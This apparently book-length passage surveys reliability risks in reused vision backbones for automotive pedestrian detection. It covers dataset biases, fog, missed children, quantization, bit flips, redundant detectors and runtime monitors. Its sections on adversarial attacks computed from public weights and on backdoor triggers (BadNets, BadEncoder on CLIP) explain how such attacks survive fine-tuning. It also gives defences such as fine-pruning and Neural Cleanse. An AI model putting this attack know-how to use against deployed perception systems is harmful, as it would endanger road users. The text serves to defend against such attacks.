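This advice assumes that the developer knows about the bias. Recent medical studies show that a bias can survive fine-tuning when the task images contain the same misleading pattern. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a transformer for chest X-rays in which one attention unit concentrated on text printed in the corner of the image. This happened in 123 test images before fine-tuning and in 121 of them afterwards. The text helped predict disease in the training data because it varied between hospitals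 with different disease rates, so a network trained from scratch on these X-rays could learn the same shortcut.

Fine-tuning can even strengthen a shortcut. In *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), fine-tuning on a small set of eye images nearly doubled a model's reliance on signs of age, with no gain in accuracy. On a larger set, it raised accuracy considerably without a similar increase in that reliance. The sets also differed in how closely age and disease were correlated, so size may not explain the different results.

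Pretraining can weaken a bias too. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a test in which the colour of an animal was a misleading clue to whether it was a cat or a dog. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour, while one with ImageNet weights relied more on the animal itself, probably because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that ImageNet weights pass on some reliance on where things are in the image, but that networks trained from scratch relied on it slightly more.

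Finished systems sometimes inherit weaknesses from the pretraining data. This is most likely when the backbone is frozen or there are few task images to train on, and a developer who knows what to look for can often correct the weaknesses.

### Fog, blur and noise

Poor visibility lowers accuracy much more than most of these biases do. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a YOLOv5m drone detector scored 0.956 mAP in clear images and 0.048 in the heaviest simulated fog. Fog may harm other detectors less, because drones against a plain sky already have little contrast.

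Several newer designs have the same problem. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applied 59 kinds of damage, from fog and blur to broken sensors and faulty cables, to COCO's 5,000 validation images and tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR on them. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested the same four detectors and found that their scores fell similarly as the damage increased. In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026), COCO-trained YOLO models performed worst under noise and strong blur, which destroy fine detail. In *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a study of surveillance video, noise, motion blur and snow at the highest setting cut one transformer-based detector's score to about a third.

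Published robustness scores are hard to compare because the usual severity levels, 1 to 5, have no fixed meaning. Becker and colleagues measured "Gaussian blur" in two widely used programs. At level 1, one left the image unchanged while the other blurred it. A supplier's claim that a detector tolerates blur up to level 3 means little unless the supplier names the program.

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 48 km/h on a dry road. The car needed 25.55 metres to stop comfortably, so five COCO-trained detectors had to reach an average confidence of 0.75 in the sign before the car came that close. Fog and a low or absent sun harmed detection most, and objects that partly hid the sign delayed its recognition further. Performance also worsened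 in a smaller set of tests with a real vehicle, as the simulation had predicted.

Reuse is not the basic cause of these detectors' errors in fog, although they all learned from COCO. Fog removes information from the image whatever the network has learned, and a detector trained from scratch on clear images would also have little chance to learn what a pedestrian looks like in fog.

Training on foggy images, the obvious remedy, raised the drone detector's score in moderate fog from 0.229 to 0.829. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reports the same pattern for three sizes of YOLO11. Models trained only on clear images scored lowest in fog, and their scores varied most with its density. Cleaning up the images with another program before detection helped these models, but including fog in training helped more. Both studies used simulated fog,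 which may be easier to learn than real fog.

Broad pretraining may make a network less sensitive to such damage, as DINOv3's larger lead on the unusual images of COCO-O suggests. This may be because the network has already seen similar images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that huge collections of web images already include blurred, noisy and foggy pictures. Networks trained on them do well on older robustness tests, but those tests no longer measure how a network handles something new. When the researchers tested networks on six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures, accuracy was much lower and varied far more. A network's familiarity with fog is still useful to a carmaker, but it doesn't guarantee good results with a kind of damage that the web images lack.

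### Pedestrians whom detectors miss more often

A detector's average score can also hide that it detects some groups of people less reliably than others. The evidence is strongest for children. In 2019, Martim Brandão added age and gender labels to an older set of pedestrian photographs and tested 24 leading detection methods on them. All 24 missed children more often than adults. Differences between men and women were not statistically significant.

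Researchers disagree more about skin tone. In 2019, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* that standard detectors were less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin in a set of US driving images. Neither the time of day nor partly hidden pedestrians fully explained the gap. A 2023 study of eight pedestrian detectors by Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues, first titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported a gap of about 7.5 percentage points by skin tone and nearly 20 by age. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, emphasizes the age gap, still about 20 points, and no longer includes skin tone among its headline findings.

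Skin tone is hard to label in street images. The 2023 study had about 20,000 age labels but only about 3,500 for skin tone, because many pedestrians are too far away, too poorly lit or facing away from the camera. With fewer people to compare, differences between the skin-tone groups in lighting, distance or location can easily distort the result.

Reused weights probably aren't the main reason detectors miss children. Children are smaller, so they cover fewer pixels at a given distance, and they appear less often in most collections of street images. A network trained from scratch on the same images would have both problems. The 24 methods Brandão evaluated also used different features and training sets, which makes a single inherited cause unlikely. Pretraining images could contribute to differences in detection by skin tone, but these studies were not designed to separate their effect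 from that of the detector's own training images.

Predicting such gaps from tests of the backbone alone is also risky. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared CLIP models before and after they were adapted to describe images and answer questions about them. A model that did better for men or for lighter-skinned people before adaptation did not reliably do so afterwards. If the same is true of pedestrian detection, a developer has to measure the gaps in the finished detector, with test data that includes enough children and enough people of each skin tone to give a clear answer.

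### Attacks computed on a public backbone

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an image, or to an object in front of the camera, that makes a network give a wrong answer. The change can be too small for people to notice, because an image contains many numbers and small changes to each can add up to a large effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and if the change to each one shifts a network's score by 0.0001 in the same direction, the total shift is about 15.

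To find a harmful change, an attacker usually needs to know how the network responds to its inputs. A manufacturer can keep its own weights secret, but if it started from a public backbone, the attacker can download a close relative. For a simple model with a weighted sum as its score, the effect of a change δ on the product is

$$w_{\text{product}}\cdot\delta=w_{\text{public}}\cdot\delta+(w_{\text{product}}-w_{\text{public}})\cdot\delta$$

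The attacker can calculate the first term on the right from the public file. The second term depends on how far fine-tuning moved the weights. If a change to the input shifts the public model's score by 15 and fine-tuning contributes −3, the product's score still shifts by 12. If the developer froze the backbone, its features change by exactly the same amount in both networks, although the developer's own layers may affect the score differently.

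Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of over 500 papers, that the weaknesses of shared image encoders such as CLIP spread to the systems built on them. How far they spread varies by product, partly because heavy fine-tuning makes the public encoder a less accurate guide for an attacker to the one in the product. A printed pattern meant to fool the system also has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light. A tracker that combines many images may ignore an error that appears in only one.

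A network trained from scratch can still be fooled by deliberately altered images. Researchers have known since 2013 that an image altered to fool one network often fools another with different weights, even when the two learned from different images. Pavlitska and colleagues add that this weakness may be inherent in the way neural networks separate classes, in which case better data won't fully remove it. Reuse makes attacks easier because an attacker can design them on a close copy of the target, which works better than using an unrelated network. A company that trains its own weights and keeps them private gains some protection, but it still has to test for attacks.

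### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a weakness deliberately put into a network, which works normally until a particular pattern appears and then gives a wrong answer. The idea goes back to *BadNets* (2017) by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg. They built a US traffic sign detector with a trigger and reused it for Swedish signs, retraining only the last layers. The trigger still reduced the Swedish version's accuracy by 25 percentage points on average.

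The trigger survives for the same reason as w₂ in the two-input model. Clean task images never contain the pattern, so fine-tuning tends to leave the network's response to it largely unchanged. Ordinary tests miss the trigger because their images don't contain it either. Salman and colleagues' yellow square was a mild version of such a trigger, and their results suggest that the risk is greatest with a frozen backbone.

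Large general-purpose backbones can carry triggers as well. In *BadEncoder* (2021), Jia, Liu and Gong showed that classifiers built on a tampered image encoder could inherit a trigger while remaining accurate on normal images. The encoders they tested included CLIP, and the three existing defences they tried were insufficient.

Defenders have several options, none of them certain to work:

- Fine-tuning all the layers weakens many triggers, though Salman and colleagues found that some of the effect can remain.
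- A method called fine-pruning, from 2018, removes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean images, since a trigger may depend on them, and then fine-tunes the rest.
- Neural Cleanse, from 2019, searches for a small pattern that would push images of every kind into one class. If it finds an unusually small one, the network may have a trigger.
- Developers who know the pattern can add it to their training images with the correct labels. They rarely know it.

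Reusing a network can introduce a trigger planted by its outside publisher. A company avoids this risk if it trains a network from scratch on its own trusted images. Training from scratch on public images still carries some risk, because someone may have altered a few of them.

### Conversion to low precision

Software tools can also change a network's behaviour, even if its weights were fine. Developers normally train networks with 32-bit numbers, but many small chips run them with 8-bit numbers, which are faster and use less power. An 8-bit number has only 256 values, so the conversion software has to round. If a feature ranges from 0 to 6, those values are 6/255, or about 0.024, apart, so anything below 0.012 becomes zero.

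The conversion software usually sets the range by running the network on sample images. If one odd image produces a value of 60 and the software extends the range to include it, the steps become ten times as large and values below about 0.12 round to zero. A weak response to a distant pedestrian could vanish. Two companies that start with identical weights may therefore get different detectors if they use different sample images.

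In 2017, Google engineers reported that an 8-bit version of ResNet-50 scored 74.9% on ImageNet, compared with 76.4% for the original. Better methods have since reduced such losses. Nvidia engineers reported in 2020 that they could keep accuracy within 1% of the original on every network they studied.

A small drop in average accuracy after conversion can hide a larger number of changed answers. On 10,000 images, a fall from 76.4% to 74.9% means 150 fewer correct answers. That could be 150 new errors, or 400 new errors and 250 corrections. A detector can also miss an object if conversion slightly lowers a confidence score that was just above the threshold. SMIRK, with its threshold of 0.448, would miss a pedestrian whose score fell from 0.455 to 0.440. Developers should compare the original and converted networks image by image, especially on distant and partly hidden people.

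A network trained from scratch goes through the same rounding, so the problem isn't specific to public weights. However, products may share the conversion software and its default settings.

### Random bit errors

Radiation or electrical interference occasionally flips a bit in a memory chip from 0 to 1 or back, which can change a network's numbers. Most flips have no noticeable effect, but a few are disastrous because of the way computers store numbers.

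A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, and 23 for the remaining digits. The exponent sets the number's size, so flipping its highest bit in a small weight multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. A weight of 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the huge value spreads through later layers.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, simulated bit flips in ResNet-50. They counted silent errors, in which the network misclassifies an image it would otherwise get right and gives no warning. A single random bit flip in the weights caused a silent error for 1.8% of images. Nearly all of these errors came from flips in the highest exponent bit.

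The team then tested range limits, which they set by running the network on about 143,000 training images and recording the largest normal value in each layer. When the network is in use, extra layers check for values above those limits. The Ranger method replaces an excessive value with the limit, and the Clipper method replaces it with zero. Neither requires retraining. The table shows the percentage of images with a silent error when the researchers flipped only sign and exponent bits, which causes errors more often than random flips across all 32 bits.

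| Simulated bit errors | No protection | Ranger | Clipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in the weights | 8.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| 10 in the weights | 49.9 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 1 in intermediate results | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 in intermediate results | 37.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Setting the bad value to zero works better for weight errors, probably because a missing feature does less damage than one stuck at its maximum.

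Geissler and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-50 retrained to classify road users in traffic camera images. One weight error caused silent errors in 6.8% of images. In 2.8% of images the mistake was dangerous, such as classifying a pedestrian as a car or as background. Clipper reduced both figures to about zero. Normal values reached at most 19 in this network, compared with up to 45 in the ImageNet version. A developer who fine-tunes a network should therefore measure the limits again, because limits copied from the original could be too loose.

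These percentages apply only once a bit error has happened and don't measure how often errors occur. Many systems have memory that corrects single flipped bits, although it may not cover the whole network or handle several flips at once. The results are for number formats with eight exponent bits. In an 8-bit whole number, a single flip can change a value by at most half the range, so converting the network to that format should make extreme values much less likely.

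Results for classifiers may not carry over to a complete driving network. In the master's thesis *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, Munir (2026) tested YOLOP, a network that finds vehicles, drivable road and lane lines together. Munir simulated several patterns of damage to its weights, with 385 cases of each. Damage along a row of weights, or spreading out like cracks in glass, did much more harm than damage at a single point. The lane-line output degraded most, while confidence in detected objects stayed fairly stable. A check that looks only at detection confidence could therefore miss a serious fault.

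Bit errors would also affect a network trained from scratch. Geissler and colleagues found silent error rates of 2.4% for VGG-16 and 2.2% for AlexNet, two older designs, which are similar to the 1.8% for ResNet-50. The errors come from the hardware and the number format, and range limits can protect a company's own network just as they protect a public one.

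## Whether a second network can cover the first one's errors

If a detector misses some pedestrians, an obvious remedy is to add a second detector and brake when either of them finds someone. Engineers duplicate aircraft computers and pumps for the same reason. The argument for doing this with networks has three steps:

1. Each network misses a pedestrian with probability p.
2. The networks' errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other any more likely.
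3. Both networks therefore miss the same pedestrian with probability p × p = p².

If p is 0.01, one network misses one pedestrian in 100, and the pair misses only one in 10,000. A developer can estimate p from test images, but independence is an assumption. Without it, the calculation needs a conditional probability:

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})$$

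If the second network also misses half of the pedestrians that the first one misses, the pair misses one pedestrian in 200, 50 times as many as the argument predicts.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. An N-version system runs several separately written programs and usually takes the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

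Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

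Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times as many as the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. A program from the University of California, Irvine, failed in fewer than one case in 1,000 overall, but it failed in all 323 cases where one program from the University of Virginia failed.

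The programmers made similar mistakes without talking to each other. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the task. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways.

Critics objected that students aren't professional developers. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, adds that the launch task may be close to a worst case because of its logic. But later experiments on other tasks also found shared failures, which limited the benefit of diversity. In one NASA project, a three-program system failed on average a quarter as often as a single program. In a flight-control project with better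 quality control, a three-program system failed about one-thirteenth as often.

Bishop also reports that the specification was the major source of shared faults in the early experiments. In one German project, errors and gaps in the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults developers found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the individual mistakes but left most of the shared ones. Training images and labels play a similar role for networks. Several detectors can learn the same omission from them, and a test set with that omission won't reveal it.

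### Some inputs are hard for every version

Programs can fail together even if no two programmers make the same mistake. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why with a short piece of mathematics. For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. This is a measure of how hard the input is. If p is the average of θ over all inputs, two independently written programs fail together with probability

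$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=p^2+\text{Var}(\theta)$$

If two independently developed programs each fail with probability p on a random input, the probability that both fail on the same input is higher than p² unless all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose a car passes 1,000 pedestrians, 900 in clear weather and 100 in fog. Two networks each miss 1% of the people in clear weather and half of those in fog, and within each group their errors are independent. Each network misses 9 + 50 = 59 people, or 5.9%. Multiplying the overall miss rates gives 1,000 × 0.059² ≈ 3.5 people missed by both networks, but the expected number in fog alone is 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25.

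According to Bishop, later theorists refined this result to allow for development methods that find different inputs hard. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties for two methods, then

$$P(\text{both fail})=p_A\,p_B+\text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance can be negative, in which case both networks miss the same person less often than independence predicts. If the second network were replaced with a sensor that also misses 59 people, but 58 of them in clear weather and one in the fog, the number of people missed by both channels would fall from 25 to about one, although neither channel would be more accurate than before. The best partner for a network is therefore one that tends to fail in different scenes, and it may have a higher error rate than other candidates.

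Developers can't easily prove independence by testing, because joint failures of good systems are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a pair fails together less than once in a million encounters, they would need about three million test encounters with no joint failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very high reliability levels life-critical software needs.

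### Measuring whether two networks err together

Two accurate networks agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Error consistency corrects for this. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent networks with the same accuracies. A κ of 1 means the networks fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than independent networks would.

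Suppose two networks are each right on 900 of 1,000 images, and both are wrong on 60. They are then both right on 860, so they agree on 920 and c_obs = 0.92. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the images, so κ = 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.56. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that for two equally accurate networks, a κ of 0.56 means the second network behaves as if it copied the first one's result on 56% of the images and worked independently on the rest.

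Error consistency (κ) can mislead a safety engineer when the two networks differ in accuracy. Suppose one network fails on 10 of 1,000 images and another fails on 200, including all of those 10. The second network covers none of the first one's errors, yet κ is only 0.08. An engineer assessing a backup learns more from counting how many of the first network's errors the second one repeats.

Klein and colleagues also found that small tests give very uncertain estimates of κ. With 400 images, the range of plausible values is about 0.2 wide. They reanalysed two well-known benchmarks that compare vision networks with people and found that many of the reported differences between networks were not statistically significant.

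### Different designs and different training

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to compare networks with people. They found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet made errors on much the same images, even when their architectures differed considerably. Error consistency between networks and people was only slightly above chance.

A year later, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk varied the training as well. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), they combined the features of two networks and measured how much accuracy improved. The gain was larger when the networks had learned from different datasets than when they differed only in their random starting weights. The best combination was a ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP, which was trained with image captions. Together, these studies suggested that developers who want two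 networks to make different errors should change the training data and task, not just the architecture.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 small pictures. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of the other models, so design affected how much the errors overlapped even when the training data was identical. However, the other models included decision trees and logistic regression, which differ from a convolutional network far more than one detector usually differs from another. The networks were also tiny, and the test used only 500 pictures.

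*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. Which questions the models got right had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family, where models share much of their design and training, and still 0.53 between families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were worth only about three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions in the main benchmark, the best model was right but the weighted vote of all 17 was wrong.

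A standard formula shows why extra voters add so little. If n models have an average correlation of r, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Five models with a correlation of 0.67 are worth 5 / 3.68, or about 1.4.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. If the same is true of vision networks, two better detectors would each miss fewer people, but the second would detect a smaller share of the people the first one missed.

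A person may be a more independent check than a second network. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) found that people's errors on distorted pictures matched other people's errors more closely than any network's did. This is an argument for keeping a human driver in the loop, as long as the driver is watching the road.

### Seven detectors on a simulated drive

None of those studies tested detectors, which have to find several objects in each image. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven detectors on images from CARLA, a driving simulator that provides the true position of every object. Three were the smallest versions of YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11, and a fourth was RT-DETR. The other three were RetinaNet and FCOS, both convolutional detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone, and SSD, an older design with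 a VGG-16 backbone. The simulated car had five forward cameras, 30 centimetres apart, which each recorded 2,000 images. All seven detectors processed the images from the central camera.

Nagao and Machida define two measures. For each image, they list every real object and every false detection by any of the detectors. They then work out the share of this list that every detector gets wrong and the share that at least one gets wrong, and average both over all the images:

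$$\text{coverage}=1-\text{share that all get wrong}$$

$$\text{certainty}=1-\text{share that at least one gets wrong}$$

Suppose two detectors look at three people, Ann, Ben and Cem. Both find Ann, only one finds Ben, and neither finds Cem. Coverage, the share of people found by at least one detector, is 2/3. Certainty, the share found by both, is 1/3. Coverage is the best result from any way of combining the detectors, because no voting rule can recover Cem. Certainty is the worst result from any sensible rule, since all such rules keep Ann.

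The two measures can also be used to calculate how often one detector repeats another's errors. For YOLOv8n and YOLO11n, coverage was 0.8548 and certainty 0.7683. Both detectors were wrong on 1 − 0.8548 = 14.5% of the objects, and at least one was wrong on 1 − 0.7683 = 23.2%. Adding these figures counts each detector's errors once, so their average error rate is (14.5 + 23.2) / 2 = 18.8%. A detector with that error rate would share 14.5 / 18.8 = 77% of its errors with its partner.

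The same calculation for four of the 21 pairs gives:

| Pair | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Average error rate | Errors the partner repeats | Joint errors compared with p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLO11n | 14.5% | 23.2% | 18.8% | 77% | 4.1 times |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 15.8% | 29.8% | 22.8% | 69% | 3.0 times |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 8.7% | 25.1% | 16.9% | 51% | 3.0 times |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | 19.6% | 36% | 1.8 times |

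These figures are approximate because the two measures are averages over images with different numbers of objects, but the differences between pairs are large. YOLO11n would correct only about a quarter of YOLOv8n's errors, while FCOS and SSD would correct nearly two thirds of each other's. FCOS and SSD had the lowest overlap of all 21 pairs, but even they failed together almost twice as often as they would if their errors were independent.

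Nagao and Machida attribute the pattern to architecture, since similar designs tend to make similar errors. Their results for the three YOLO detectors fit this explanation, but those for SSD do not. SSD has a different backbone and comes from a different research group, yet it shared 67% to 72% of its errors with the YOLO detectors, almost as many as they shared with each other. RetinaNet and FCOS, which use the same backbone, shared only 51% of their errors.

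One possible reason is that SSD and the small YOLO detectors are the weakest of the group and may all miss small, distant objects. Shared training data could also be responsible. Nagao and Machida don't say what data the detectors were trained on, so their results can't separate the effects of architecture and training data. They also used only one simulated town, and successive images from a drive are often nearly identical, so their 2,000 images provide less evidence than 2,000 independent ones would.

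### More cameras, more detectors and voting

Nagao and Machida also tried giving the same detector more views. With YOLOv8n on the central camera alone, coverage was 0.806. Adding a second camera raised it to 0.845, and using all five raised it to 0.903. Using only the central camera but adding RT-DETR raised coverage from 0.806 to 0.904, so adding one different detector helped about as much as adding four cameras. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of the extra cameras, because the researchers counted only objects that the central camera could see.

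Adding more detectors of the same kind helped much less. The three YOLO detectors together reached a coverage of only 0.869, compared with 0.929 for FCOS and SSD together. Adding RT-DETR to FCOS and SSD raised coverage to 0.947, the highest of any group of three.

High coverage only means that at least one detector is right about each object, and the system still has to work out which one. When Nagao and Machida accepted every box that either FCOS or SSD produced, the pair scored 0.551 mAP, less than FCOS alone (0.570). The best pairs reached 0.591, barely above RetinaNet alone (0.588). Four detectors scored 0.609 when a box needed at least two votes, but adding SSD lowered the score to 0.559.

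Accepting every box from every detector means a braking system misses fewer pedestrians, but it also keeps every false detection and so causes more phantom braking. Requiring all the detectors to agree has the opposite effect. A second network can reduce both kinds of error only if the system has some way to tell which network is right when they disagree.

Sometimes detecting a disagreement between the channels is enough. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway control system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This works for trains because stopping is usually safe. A car on a motorway has no equally safe response, since braking hard for every disagreement would cause accidents. Comparing the outputs also can't reveal an error if both networks miss the same pedestrian.

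### Monitors that predict failures

A runtime monitor has an easier task than a second detector because it only has to warn that the first detector may have missed a pedestrian, without having to find them. The car can then slow down or ask the driver to take over.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, distinguish monitors that are part of the network from external ones, which check its input, its internal features or its output. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images is an external monitor of the input. Many monitors work this way, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar images can be harmless and familiar ones dangerous. For example, a detector may handle a strangely painted bus well but miss a pedestrian on an ordinary street.

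Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor to predict missed people directly. It watches a YOLOv8 detector with the help of DINO, the 2021 predecessor of DINOv2 and DINOv3. The weights of both networks stay frozen. For each image, the monitor works as follows:

1. It takes the detector's three feature maps and merges them.
2. It runs DINO on the same image and gets a summary of 768 numbers.
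3. Attention layers let the merged detector features draw on DINO's summary.
4. Two small networks turn the detector features and the DINO summary into vectors of 64 numbers each.
5. The monitor measures the angle between the vectors and raises an alarm if it is too large.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained the monitor on COCO images that contain people. They labelled an image safe if YOLOv8 had found everyone in it and unsafe if it had missed anyone. Training pulled the two vectors together for safe images and pushed them apart for unsafe ones.

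The monitor accepts an image only if the cosine of the angle between two vectors of 64 numbers is above 0.843. Two random vectors of this kind are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically within about 0.125 of zero, so features that the monitor can't interpret should normally trigger an alarm.

The team set this threshold so that the monitor would reject about 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. On new COCO images, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. The monitor did far less well under distribution shift:

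| Images | People found without the monitor | People found in accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six shifts, including cartoons and sketches | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for new kinds of image as well, but its results table doesn't support this. In the weather test, which matters most for a car, YOLOv8 still missed more than a quarter of the people even in the images that the monitor accepted. A threshold chosen on ordinary images is a poor guide to performance in fog, even if it is set by a statistical method called conformal prediction.

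The monitor also adds a delay, because the system has to run DINO as well as the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues call the extra computation significant but give no running time. They suggest checking only some video frames. If a camera records 30 frames per second and the monitor checks every tenth, a car at 100 km/h travels about nine metres between checks.

### When the detector and its monitor share a backbone

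This kind of monitor works best when DINO and the detector fail on different images. If DINO's features represent a half-hidden pedestrian and YOLOv8's don't, the mismatch can trigger an alarm. But some detectors, including the larger versions of DEIMv2, now have backbones derived from DINOv3. If such a detector and DINO both miss the same pedestrian, their features may agree, and the monitor may accept the image.

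The monitor's independence from the detector depends on what the two networks share. If both used the same frozen backbone, the monitor would compare the backbone's features with a processed version of those features. It could still learn which scenes cause trouble, such as crowds, because its training labels show where the detector failed. But it would have no independent representation of a scene that the backbone misrepresents. A monitor with the original DINO and a detector with DINOv3 have different weights, but both networks learned partly from ImageNet.

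Zimmermann and colleagues tested only a YOLOv8 detector, so the size of this effect is unknown. Their monitor isn't fully independent of the detector either, because it takes the detector's features as input and was trained on the same COCO images. A detector usually makes fewer errors on its training images than on new ones, so the monitor's training may have included too few examples of the errors that occur in use.

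A developer with a DINO-based detector can reduce the risk by giving the monitor a different backbone. This appears to sacrifice little performance. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DINO with CLIP or SigLIP, the share of people found in accepted COCO images changed by less than one percentage point.

### Noticing something new

The machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich expects features from large general-purpose models to greatly improve a perception system's ability to detect things absent from its training data. He holds that perception systems must estimate their own uncertainty so that the controller can act cautiously, and that this is hardest for such unfamiliar things. A network trained only to find cars and pedestrians is unlikely to learn features that mark a sofa on the road as unusual, whereas a general backbone was probably trained on many images of sofas.

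Keser and colleagues' tests of frozen backbones on driving images support this view. They modelled the distribution of features in normal training images, then flagged any new image whose features would be rare under that model. General backbones did this better than earlier methods, both for unexpected objects and for changes in weather or lighting. When they discarded the flagged images, a separate network that labels every pixel was more accurate on the remaining ones than on the full set, so the flagged images were often ones on which that network made errors.

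Zimmermann and colleagues got less encouraging results. They tested several methods that look for unfamiliar features, and on ordinary COCO images these raised the share of people found from 64.3% to at most 65.5%. Most of the missed people were probably small or partly hidden rather than unfamiliar. On the six shifted sets, one of these methods reached 32.4% with YOLOv8's own features and 31.7% with DINO's, so general features gave no advantage there. Dietterich may well be right about novelty, but many of a detector's errors happen in familiar scenes.

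### Radar, lidar, maps and time

Engineers often recommend radar or lidar for the second channel instead of another camera network. Radar works in fog and darkness, and lidar measures distance with its own laser pulses, so it needs no street lighting. These sensors tend to fail in different scenes than cameras do, so the covariance in the earlier formula can be small or even negative. A second network on the same camera can't provide this benefit, because no network can detect a pedestrian who isn't visible in the image.

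These sensors can also make a safety rule much simpler. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. A laser can measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the robot stops if that is less than its braking distance. The robot doesn't need to recognise what the obstacle is. The rule is harder to apply on a road, where a car constantly passes close to posts, parked vehicles and people on the pavement.

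Each sensor also has its own weaknesses. People reflect radar much more weakly than cars do, and a person standing still is hard to distinguish from a kerb or a signpost. Dense fog scatters lidar pulses as well as visible light, so the lidar and the camera can fail together. Ferreira and colleagues add that backup sensors can help when a camera is faulty but not when familiar things look or behave in unfamiliar ways, as with an overturned truck. The sensors may all measure the truck correctly, but the software that interprets their data may never have learned what an overturned truck looks like.

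The benefit also depends on how the system combines its sensors. In SMIRK, the camera network runs only after the radar has detected an object on a collision course. The radar therefore prevents some ghost braking, but the system will miss a pedestrian if either the radar or the camera network does.

The night tests by Kidd and Spivey suggest that this matters in real cars. The Honda and the Mazda hit the mannequin in most trials, even though each has a forward radar as well as a camera. The Subaru, which relies on two cameras, rarely hit it. The cars differed in many other ways, so the tests don't show that two cameras are better than a camera and a radar. But two cameras side by side can measure distance from the small difference between their views, which gives the software evidence of an obstacle even if it doesn't recognise a person.

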